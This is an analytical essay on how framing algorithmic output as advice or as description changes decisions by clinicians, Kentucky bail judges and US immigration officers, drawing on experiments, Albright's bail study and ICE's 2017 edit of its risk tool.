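In the hotline experiment, clinicians also followed the unbiased model less closely when it gave flags than when it gave recommendations, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was clear among non-experts. Adam and colleagues analysed whether participants called the police, not whether that was the right choice, so their figures don't show how many correct choices the recommendations added or the flags lost.

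Clinicians heeded the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model pointed to the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. But this doesn't explain why clinicians who read recommendations followed them, even though just as many pointed to the police. There may also be less of a difference to explain than the ratios of 1.57 and 0.87 suggest, since the difference between them is only on the edge of significance.

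The study also used an old model, GPT-2. Participants read a short message from it that gave no reasons, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Clinicians now encounter language models that write fluent paragraphs and cite papers. GPT-2's age matters more for predicting how much clinicians would follow a current model than for comparing the two wordings, because participants never conversed with it.

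### A summary with and without advice

Trauma teams have minutes to decide whether an injured child needs blood or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) first asked 19 physicians at a children's hospital what a decision aid should show them. Seventeen wanted recommended treatments, and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need a given treatment. In later interviews, some physicians found risk levels hard to interpret alone. One imagined reading "medium risk" and wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?" A judge who reads "moderate risk" beside Maria's name also has to work out whether it is a recommendation.

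Mastrianni and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, from six health systems. Each clinician listened to 12 cases based on real patients and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The recordings averaged 91 seconds, and a countdown gave clinicians 30 more seconds to finish.

Three cases came with no aid. Three came with a summary that filled in as the recording played, listing injuries and vital signs and highlighting abnormal ones. Six came with the same kind of summary, followed at the end of the recording by a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment. The researchers simulated the tool so that each clinician received nine right recommendations and three wrong ones, an accuracy of 75%.

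The experiment produced 816 decisions, excluding those of one clinician who had technical problems. Mastrianni and colleagues also report odds ratios, but theirs are for making a correct decision.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

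Clinicians with no aid were right about 56% of the time. With recommendations, they were right 64% of the time when they chose an answer before the recording ended and 68% when they chose afterwards. They took no longer to decide with either kind of aid than with none.

Only the comparison with no aid is statistically significant. The comparison between the two displays is the one relevant to description and advice, and its interval runs from no benefit to about twice the odds of being right. Even a clear difference between the displays would have been hard to attribute to the advice, because the risk prediction appeared at the same time.

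The timing of the answers also casts doubt on how much the recommendations contributed. Many clinicians answered while the recording was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. Of the early answers they didn't later change, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with only a summary, even though the two displays were of the same kind until the recording ended. Clinicians corrected 16 wrong answers after a recommendation appeared, which removed those answers from the early group. With more than 300 early answers, 16 corrections are too few to explain the whole difference. Chance or the mix of cases may account for the rest.

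### How clinicians treated right and wrong recommendations

Mastrianni and colleagues traced what happened to each decision in the cases with recommendations.

| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Final answer matched it | 132 | 34 |
| Final answer didn't match it | 69 | 36 |
| Time ran out | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

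When clinicians saw a recommendation while their decision was still open, their final decision matched it 65% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. In most of these matches, the clinician had chosen the same answer before seeing the recommendation (88 of 132 matches with right recommendations and 26 of 34 with wrong ones).

Leaving those cases out, as von Felten and colleagues did, gives a better picture. Clinicians had a wrong answer before seeing a right recommendation 66 times, and they switched to the right answer 15 of those times (23%). They had a right answer before seeing a wrong recommendation 31 times, and gave it up twice (6%). The clinicians usually kept their answers, especially when they were right. The numbers are small, though, and the paper's breakdown of the 69 mismatches doesn't account for three of them.

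Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct recommendations and those made with incorrect ones. They suggest that conflicting recommendations may have helped by making clinicians reconsider. One emergency physician said this happened to them and was useful even when the tool was wrong. Alternatively, the recommendations may have had little effect either way, since so many answers were already fixed.

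In comments afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried that overruling the tool could lead to distrust within the team or to legal trouble, and one surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency. Physicians in the earlier interviews had raised the same concern about recommendations that ended up in a patient's record. The EDPS also described this fear of overriding.

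### How often advice has to be right

The hotline experiment seems to favour description and the trauma experiment seems to favour advice. Both could be right if the value of advice depends on how often it is correct. Suppose clinicians already have a description. Adding a recommendation raises their accuracy by g percentage points when it is right and lowers it by h points when it is wrong. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, the average change is

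$$pg - (1-p)h$$

and advice beats description only when

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

In an invented example, if a correct recommendation raises accuracy by 10 points (g = 10) and a wrong one lowers it by 30 (h = 30), the tool has to be right more than 75% of the time for the recommendation to raise accuracy on average. At 90%, adding the recommendation would raise accuracy by an average of 6 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30), and at 60% it would lower it by 6 points. If a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by only 10 points, the tool would have to be right just over half the time. The 83% that the icing aid needed comes from the same calculation, with no aid as the baseline.

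In the hotline experiment, clinicians followed biased recommendations about as closely as unbiased ones, which suggests that they were poor at filtering out bad advice. We would expect h to be high for such readers, and the researchers had deliberately given some of them a bad model. In the trauma experiment, clinicians almost never gave up a right answer for wrong advice, so h was probably low, and a tool that was right 75% of the time may have been well above the threshold.

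This reconciliation is plausible but untested. Adam and colleagues didn't score choices as right or wrong, and Mastrianni and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the summary, so g and h can't be estimated from either experiment. Both could also change with p, and h would rise if clinicians checked a tool less as it improved, as the pilots did.

Counting every error equally is another simplification. Letting a child bleed to death without a transfusion is worse than giving one needlessly, and a hospital could weight g and h accordingly, much as Wynants and colleagues weighted missed cancers and needless operations.

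A hospital that checks only a tool's overall accuracy can also approve recommendations that harm one group. With the invented numbers, presenting a hotline tool's output as a recommendation would be worthwhile if the tool was right 90% of the time overall. But if it was right only 60% of the time for African-American callers, the same change would make decisions about them worse.

### Advice from language models

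In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, producing 736 pairs of answers. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time. These physicians deferred far more than the trauma clinicians did.

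Physicians were much more likely to accept the model's answer when a citation supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. They adopted right answers 77% of the time with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. They resisted wrong answers only 35% of the time with a supporting citation, compared with 92% without one.

With g = 43 and h = 57, the break-even point is 57%. Among cases where only the physician or only the model was right, answers with supporting citations would lead to more correct decisions only if the model was right more than 57% of the time. This calculation assumes that the citations themselves caused the difference. The researchers sorted answers by whether a citation supported them, and the supported answers may have differed in other ways, such as by being more plausible to begin with.

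NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, and those with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial can't show how much of the difference came from the benefit of good advice and how much from the harm of bad advice, because no group worked from a description or without any AI output.

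Digital Health Insights (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some participants saw only an AI prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model. According to Digital Health Insights, adding explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

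*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, appears to describe the same study. Physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when an explanation from a language model came first. Physicians otherwise tended to use explanations to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople were more likely to adopt them.

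The hotline and trauma results may also differ because of when participants saw the model's output. Adam and colleagues showed it together with the call, before participants had answered, whereas most of the trauma clinicians already had an answer when the recommendation appeared. A hospital that wants physicians to check a tool's advice might have more success delaying the advice than renaming it, although a delay could harm a patient who is bleeding.

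These experiments with language models varied the citations, the errors, the explanation or the timing. None of them labeled the same answer an "assessment" for some physicians and a "recommendation" for others, so the effect of the role label alone on how clinicians treat a current language model's answers is still unknown.

### Naming a treatment without recommending it

A display can also mention an action without advising it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to think aloud while they planned treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician had an AI display for three of the patients. The designs ranged from a risk score alone to a direct treatment recommendation. Some designs in between listed possible treatments or showed how often doctors had chosen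 each one for similar patients.

For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Of the six who saw no display, one considered them. One physician said they wouldn't necessarily have thought of diuretics unless the patient's breathing got worse, but found the option reasonable once they saw it.

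With only six physicians in the comparison group, chance could produce a gap of this size. Besides naming the drugs, some displays let physicians infer a preferred treatment from the risks or from what other doctors had done. Still, Sivaraman and colleagues observed that any display that named a treatment could lead a physician to consider it, whatever else the display showed about it. For a physician who hadn't thought of diuretics, seeing the word had a simple information effect, because it gave her another option to consider without telling her anything new about the patient.

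## Kentucky bail: adding a recommendation to a risk level judges already had

Unlike volunteers in an online experiment, Kentucky's bail judges have careers to protect, because they are elected and voters may hear about the people they release. In June 2011, these judges began to receive a recommendation based on a risk level they already had. The state didn't change how it calculated that level, so Albright could estimate the new recommendation's effect separately from that of the prediction.

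### Twelve questions and a phone call

After police book someone into a Kentucky jail, an officer of the state's pretrial service interviews the defendant and calculates a risk score. Within 24 hours the officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. The judge can require money for release or release the defendant without payment, which Albright calls "lenient bail". Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who can't raise the money can't pay a company to post it. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes a man arrested on drug and gun charges in 2018 who couldn't pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

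The score comes from 12 yes-or-no questions and runs from 0 to 24. Officers convert it to a risk level of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), and the judge hears only the level. Suppose Maria were jailed in Kentucky instead of the invented county. She has a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug or alcohol offences (2). Her 13 points make her a moderate risk. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and make her a high risk.

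Kentucky adjusted the points on 18 March 2011 and did not change them again until July 2013, when it switched to the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial. House Bill 463 took effect in between, on 8 June 2011. The state's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade, and the legislature recommended lenient bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

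Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer on the phone a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Many judges had a motive to do so, because the legislature was asking for far more leniency than they had been showing. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. According to Albright, a cut-off that matched their existing practice would have covered scores below 4 rather than below 14.

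Kentucky's case is unusual because judges already had the risk level when the recommendation was added. When US immigration authorities removed a recommendation to release, for example, they changed the prediction at the same time.

### How cover changes the risk a judge will accept

Albright starts from a judge who cares about her reputation and compares the expected cost of two choices. If she requires money, the defendant may fail to raise it and stay in jail, which costs her something. If the defendant pays, gets out and then misses court or is arrested again (both count as "misconduct"), Albright assumes that the judge suffers no harm, because her caution now looks justified. If she grants lenient bail, the defendant goes free, and any misconduct makes her look mistaken. She therefore requires money when

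$$\frac{\text{cost of detention}}{\text{cost of misconduct}} < \frac{\text{probability of misconduct}}{\text{probability of detention}}$$

The costs are those the judge bears. The probability of misconduct is the chance that a defendant given lenient bail commits misconduct, and the probability of detention is the chance that a defendant who faces money bail stays in jail.

Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to detaining a defendant and a loss of 5 to misconduct after lenient bail. If half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, requiring money has an expected loss of 0.5, so she prefers lenient bail only when the probability of misconduct is below 10% (0.5/5). Now suppose the legislature recommends lenient bail, and the judge can blame the legislature for part of any bad outcome. If that reduces her loss from misconduct from 5 to 3, she will accept a risk of up to about 17%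 (0.5/3). A defendant with a 13% risk would have faced money bail before the recommendation but would avoid it afterwards, although the judge has learned nothing new about him.

In the invented county, where the risk rises by four percentage points with each score, this judge would have granted lenient bail to people who score 1 or 2. With the recommendation as cover, she would grant it to people who score 1 to 4, raising the number from 200 to 400 people a year. Maria's score of 6 means a 24% risk, so she would still face money bail. The harm to the judge if Maria's release went wrong would have to fall to about 2 before the recommendation helped Maria.

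If a recommendation affected judges only by giving them information, it would not change the choices of those who already knew the risk level. A recommendation that protects judges from blame for lenient decisions should make lenient bail more common at low and moderate risk and leave it about as rare as before at high risk.

### Comparing recommended cases with high-risk cases

Lenient bail might have become more common in the summer of 2011 for other reasons, such as crowded jails. Albright therefore used high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, as a comparison group. She measured how much lenient bail rose in low- and moderate-risk cases and subtracted any change in high-risk cases. This difference-in-differences design gives the effect of the recommendation if lenient bail would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

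Albright reports a rise of 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, a relative increase of about half, in a sample of about 131,000 cases. The paper's regression table shows a rise of 16 to 17 points in 142,466 cases, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Because Kentucky changed the points in March 2011, Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law in which to check whether the two groups were moving in parallel. She found no sign that they were diverging, but a slow divergence would be hard to detect in so short a period. However, a slow divergence wouldn't produce the abrupt jump seen in June.

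House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and changed more than bail. It also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of people in jail. To account for this, Albright excluded those offences from the sample both before and after the law.

Lenient bail rose at every score from 0 to 13, but from very different starting points.

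| Risk score | Lenient bail before the law | Estimated increase | Increase as a share of cases without lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 14.8 points | 37% |
| 13 | 18% | 10.1 points | 12% |

The last column, calculated from Albright's figures, shows that the recommendation changed three times as large a share of outcomes at a score of 0 as at the other score. This suggests that judges were still weighing individual cases. If some judges had simply begun to obey the legislature and the rest had ignored it, the two shares would have been roughly equal. We would expect this difference under the model, because a defendant with no risk factors is more likely to fall just above the risk a judge used to accept, so a smaller increase in that limit is enough to change her outcome when the judge has cover.

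The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk cases given lenient bail from 31% to a little under half, so judges still overrode the legislature's recommendation about as often as they followed it. That override rate would reassure a regulator looking for independent human judgement, even though the recommendation had changed about one outcome in seven.

### Scores of 13 and 14

Albright's other design compares only defendants near the cut-off. The formula rates defendants with 13 and 14 points as almost equally risky, but after June 2011 the recommendation applied only to those with 13. If nothing else changed between the two scores, a sudden drop in lenient bail at 14 would be the effect of the recommendation.

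Two other things change at the cut-off. The judge hears "moderate" for a defendant just below it and "high" for one just above it. Defendants just above it are also more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60%, compared with about 40% just below), since one such conviction can supply the fourteenth point. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the drop at the cut-off before and after June 2011 and subtracted one from the other.

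Before the law, lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. Albright's estimate of the recommendation's effect is the difference, 6.2 points. Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

The comparison with high-risk cases averages over all low- and moderate-risk defendants, most of whom have low scores, while the comparison at the cut-off covers only the riskiest of the defendants whom the legislature wanted to spare money bail. The cut-off comparison also relies on a small number of high-scoring cases from before the law, so its estimate of 6.5 is much less precise than the 12.7 from the other comparison.

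Judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as they had before. They could have taken the lack of a recommendation as a hint to require money bail, much as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study read meaning into what a model did not show. There is no sign of that in the figures, but lenient bail was already so rare for high-risk defendants that it could not have fallen much.

### Whether the risk level itself was news

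The main difficulty with both designs is that the law also made discussion of the risk level mandatory. Before June 2011, officers and judges could leave it out of the call, and the court data don't record what they discussed. Some judges may have first heard "moderate risk" on the same call as the recommendation, so part of the increase could come from learning the assessed risk level rather than from the recommendation.

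Albright estimates how common this was by looking at the other boundary, between scores of 5 and 6. The level changes from low to moderate there, but defendants on both sides had no recommendation before the law and the same one after it. Any drop in lenient bail at this boundary should therefore come from the level alone.

| Boundary | Drop in lenient bail before the law | Drop after the law | Change |
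|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If every judge heard the risk level after the law, the level's full effect at the lower boundary is 9.9 points. Before the law, the effect was 7.9 points, or 80% of that, which suggests that judges were using the level in about 80% of cases.

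Albright then applies this figure at the upper boundary. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the extra felony convictions, all in percentage points. After the law all three were at work. Before it there was no recommendation, and the level counted in only 80% of cases:

$$R + L + F = 12.7$$

$$0.8L + F = 6.5$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

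$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L$$

L is unknown, but two assumptions limit it. Hearing "moderate" instead of "high" shouldn't make a judge harsher, so L is at least 0. Felony convictions shouldn't make a judge more lenient, so F is also at least 0, which means L is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is 29% to 39% of the 16% base, which Albright rounds to 30–40%.

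The arithmetic is correct, but the lower figure depends heavily on the 80%. If judges had used the level in 60% of cases before the law, the lower figure would be 1.9 points, and at about 51% it would be zero. The 80% comes from two uncertain estimates, and the range of 4.6 to 6.2 doesn't account for that uncertainty. Albright also has to assume that judges used the level equally often at both boundaries, and that judges who hadn't used it before responded to it like those who had.

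Albright avoids these assumptions in a simpler check of people facing only misdemeanour charges who had a risk score of 0, about 7% of cases. They had no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions, so a judge would hardly need the label "low risk" to see that they were safe. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the risk level.

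The study's estimate of the effect near the cut-off was 50% in an earlier draft, which is the figure McKay reports, and 30–40% in the April 2025 version. That December, Albright (2025) listed the study on a CV as under revision for an economics journal.

### Recommendations as reference points

Cover would explain why judges set lenient bail more often without any new information, but so would a theory from McLaughlin and Spiess. They suppose that people treat a recommendation as a reference point and feel worse about a mistake if they made it by departing from the recommendation.

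In their model, a judge pays a cost d if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble and a cost m if she releases someone who then misses court or is arrested. If she detains a harmless person against a recommendation to release, she pays an extra cost Δ. With that recommendation in front of her, she releases anyone whose risk is no higher than

$$\frac{d + \Delta}{d + m + \Delta}$$

Suppose d is 1 and m is 9. Without a recommendation, Δ is 0 and she accepts a risk of up to 10%. If departing from the recommendation adds 0.8 to the loss from a needless detention, the limit rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%.

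These are the same two limits as in the example of cover, and a researcher who saw only the judge's bail decisions couldn't tell which model produced them. The psychology differs, though, because cover makes it safer to follow the recommendation, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's model it becomes more painful to depart from it, since the judge has then passed up good advice and jailed someone for nothing.

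McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for that extra pain. The first is that a departure may lead to an audit or a public backlash. The second is loss aversion, a finding from psychology that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A judge who treats "release" as the normal outcome would experience a needless detention as a loss.

The institutional reason is close to the idea that a recommendation gives judges cover, and Albright also argues that judges can face more blame when they depart from one. But this explanation doesn't fit Kentucky well. As McKay points out, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court, so a judge who wrongly ignores a recommendation to release will rarely be found out. Critics could object to the override, but they couldn't show that it was a mistake. If Kentucky judges felt pressure to follow the legislature's advice,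 much of it probably came from themselves rather than from critics.

A recommendation to detain would be different, because a judge who released someone against it would have made a public mistake if the person were arrested again. In the same example, suppose this adds 5 to her penalty for a rearrest. Her limit for releasing someone then drops from 10% to 1/15, or about 7%. Kentucky's legislature gave no advice on high-risk defendants, so it didn't put this pressure on judges who wanted to release them.

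The theories also differ over whether the change is an improvement. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge wants what society wants, except that she is reluctant to depart from a recommendation. That reluctance makes decisions worse, because she sometimes sets aside information that the program lacks, such as how a defendant answered a question. They suggest that a program should sometimes withhold its recommendation, particularly when its prediction is least certain. In Albright's theory, a judge who fears headlines more than she minds needless detention is too cautious to begin with. The cover that a recommendation gives her could bring her choices closer to what the legislature wants.

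### What else changed with the recommendation

The recommendation came from a legislature, and a judge might follow it because she thinks elected lawmakers are entitled to set bail policy, even if she doesn't fear blame or feel a loss. If this explains much of the increase, the same recommendation might have less effect if it came from a software company.

The rule that judges must give a reason for overriding the recommendation was also new. Giving a reason took only a few words, but a judge who sets bail in minutes may choose whichever option needs no explanation. No Kentucky judges received the recommendation without the rule, so the data can't show how much of the 15 points is due to the rule.

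Albright's model leaves out one kind of information effect. She notes that the levels rank defendants without giving the probability of misconduct. A judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant a one-in-three chance of misconduct might conclude, when the legislature recommended releasing all moderate-risk defendants, that the real figure was lower. The judge would have learned about the scale rather than about the particular defendant. This could explain part of the increase at moderate risk, but it is a poor explanation for defendants with a clean record and a minor charge.

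Albright's direct evidence that recommendations give judges cover is anecdotal. In New York City, after changes to the bail laws, judges said in court that they released people only because "the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed people, and a prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. Both stories suggest that officials worry about blame and that a rule or a score affects who receives it. But neither case involved a recommendation that an official was free to refuse, since New York's judges cited a legal obligation and Milwaukee's critics cited an assessment.

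*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides more systematic evidence, from bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges who were running again became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little. The algorithm hadn't become more informative during those weeks, so the judges' exposure to voters is the likelier cause. Still, a judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation. A similar comparison in Kentucky would be more revealing because the advice there was to be lenient, so judges would follow it more closely before an election if they wanted the recommendation as cover, and less closely if they wanted to look tough.

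In what appears to be the more recent abstract, on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the result more cautiously and no longer mentions liability. The abstract attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and to judges' preferences, which fits whether the recommendations gave judges a reference point or cover from blame. The bail records support that broader claim, but they can't show whether judges expected less blame, let alone whether the public would actually have blamed them less.

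### Uneven adherence and race

In a draft from March 2024, Albright found that the recommendation widened a racial gap in bail, even though it was the same for everyone with the same risk level. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants at low or moderate risk. The recommendation increased those shares by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between white and Black defendants with identical scores.

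Even if judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have received lenient bail less often than white defendants, because their scores were higher on average (6.4, compared with 5.3) and so they were more often rated high risk. Albright calculates that the gap would then have been 3.3 percentage points. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

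Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have expected less political cover from the recommendation. These counties may also differ from others in crime rates, caseloads and local politics, and the draft doesn't separate these explanations. The April 2025 version leaves out the analysis by race, and several of the draft's other estimates have changed since, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

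Other work supports the general pattern. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient in releasing people. After allowing for different trends in different courts, she found no remaining change in racial disparities. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia also describes "tremendous variation" in how closely judges followed recommendations.

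### Fewer money bonds, but not many fewer people in jail

Albright measures the bail terms judges set in their first decision, not who ended up in jail. The American Constitution Society brief concludes that the reforms in both states had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Stevenson likewise found that the way Kentucky's judges set bail changed markedly, but releases before trial rose only slightly.

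These findings are compatible with a 15-point rise in lenient bail. Some defendants who avoided money bail because of the recommendation would have paid it anyway. Others would have been released a day or so later, because Kentucky's officers tell the court when a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours, and the judge can then change the terms. The recommendation may also have had the most influence where the judge would otherwise have set a low bail amount.

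Stevenson also found that the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Albright's estimates average over the two years after the law, so they could combine a larger early effect with a smaller later one.

Protection from blame alone can't easily explain why the change faded, because judges could point to the legislature's recommendation for as long as it remained in force. Perhaps a few released defendants committed crimes, and judges found that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped. Or perhaps judges followed it closely while it was new, then learned that nobody objected when they said "flight risk" and required money as before. A stricter override rule might have made the change last longer, but Kentucky didn't try one in these years.

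## US immigration detention: removing the recommendation to release

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people the government wants to deport, removed a recommendation by editing its software, whereas Kentucky's legislature added its recommendation through a public law. ICE kept the software's name, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), although the RCA also recommended what officers should do with the person they had arrested.

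### From the interview to the custody decision

For many of the people it arrests, ICE can legally choose between detention until their case ends, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release on conditions. A regulation requires officers to consider each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. Congress has made detention mandatory for others, including people with certain convictions.

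ICE finished introducing the RCA nationwide in January 2013. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) describes a tool that combines more than 100 factors from databases and an interview. It checks whether detention is mandatory and whether the person has a special vulnerability, such as a mental illness. It also rates danger to the public and flight risk as low, medium or high. In the first version, 0 to 4 points meant low danger and 5 to 11 meant medium danger. The designers classed drunk driving as a low-severity offence, normally worth 2 points, but gave it 7, as many as homicide, so one drunk driving charge was enough for a medium rating.

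The tool originally used these ratings to produce one of four outputs: detain without bond, detain with a suggested bond, release under supervision, or "supervisor to determine". An officer had to agree with the output or give reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor then made the final decision. ICE did not show the result to the detainee, the detainee's lawyer or the immigration judge who might later review the case.

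When the 2017 edit became public a year later, an ICE spokesperson told Vice that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". This was correct as a description of the procedure, since no one was detained or released on the software's output alone, but it gives little indication of how much the output influenced the officers.

### Fitting the tool to its users

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. Officers disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones, and headquarters kept editing the algorithm to reduce the disagreement. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) found that ICE also told supervisors they could override the algorithm where it conflicted with local detention policy.

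According to a government review that Vice reports, officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's outputs in its first year and 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. The rate fell partly because the change moved the tool's advice closer to what officers already wanted to do, so the two figures alone aren't evidence that officers became more deferential. The change doesn't explain all of it, because Koulish and Calvo also found that disagreement fell by about half, from 30%, during a year in which the algorithm stayed the same.

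Koulish and Evans date the removal of the bond recommendation to 2015. After that, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE's spokesperson said in 2018 that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility, which is hard to reconcile with their account.

### The edit of 5 June 2017

In January 2017, President Trump ordered an end to what the order called "catch and release". ICE's *Executive Order RCA/ATP Analysis* (2017), a set of internal slides dated 1 June, reviewed the software's rules to see what had to change to support that year's executive orders. Four days later, ICE removed "release" from the software's possible outputs. The same edit cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

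Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect with a regression discontinuity in time. This method works like Albright's comparison of scores 13 and 14, but the cut-off is a date. If the people ICE arrested just before 5 June were similar to those it arrested just after, and nothing else changed that day, any sudden change in releases is the effect of the new software.

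The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. When they did, supervisors became more likely to overrule them and keep the person in custody.

The weak point of Hausman's design is its assumption that nothing else changed at the time of the edit. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper on the same records, found that officers had begun to depart from the tool's advice in February 2017, months before the edit. That gradual shift wouldn't produce a sudden drop in June. But if managers told officers that same week to release fewer people, the design would attribute the effect of the instruction to the software.

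### Where the missing releases came from

Removing the release recommendation could halve releases even though officers had overridden it well over half the time and the tool had rarely made it, at least at first. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention 100% Of The Time* (2018) reports that the tool recommended release in 0.6% of cases between July 2012 and December 2013. Evans and Koulish add that later edits made fewer kinds of people eligible for a recommendation of release or bond, and sent more of them to supervisors instead.

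The cut in referrals may therefore have mattered more. The figures below are invented but fit the pattern Hausman reports. "Released" includes release on bond.

| Output | Cases before | Released | Cases after | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 270 | 81 | 90 | 27 |
| Detain | 700 | 7 | 910 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 45 |

In this example, 210 people who would previously have received a release recommendation or a referral now receive a recommendation to detain. Under the old outputs, staff would have released 66 of them, 12 after a release recommendation and 54 after a referral. If staff had kept judging these people as before, they would have released 73 of the 910 people with a detention recommendation, an override rate of 8%, but the rate rises only from 1% to 2%.

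An information effect would work in the opposite direction. An officer learns less about a person from a recommendation to detain when nearly everyone gets one. Officers who knew about the edit therefore had reason to give the recommendation less weight, though those who didn't know might have kept reading "detain" as a sign of unusual risk.

ICE also changed the tool's assessments in the same edit by altering the flight-risk scores, and Hausman can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the changed recommendations. Some officers may have detained people because the screen now showed a higher risk. The edit isn't a test of wording either, because ICE changed which outputs were available and how often each appeared. The role label "assessment" stayed the same, so it can't explain the fall in releases.

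### Overriding in one direction

Officers overrode most release recommendations but almost never overrode detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no other setting where decision-makers override detention recommendations so rarely. By contrast, judges in one criminal bail study he cites overrode 12% of release recommendations and over half of detention recommendations.

Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the pattern. An ICE officer's decision goes straight to a supervisor, while a judge who sets criminal bail doesn't need a superior's approval. But obedience to the top of the agency can't explain why officers rejected so much release advice under the Obama administration, which had introduced the tool partly to reduce detention. The officers' own preferences probably played a part, as Koulish and Calvo argue. Obedience to local managers, whose policies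 took priority over the tool's advice, may have played a part too.

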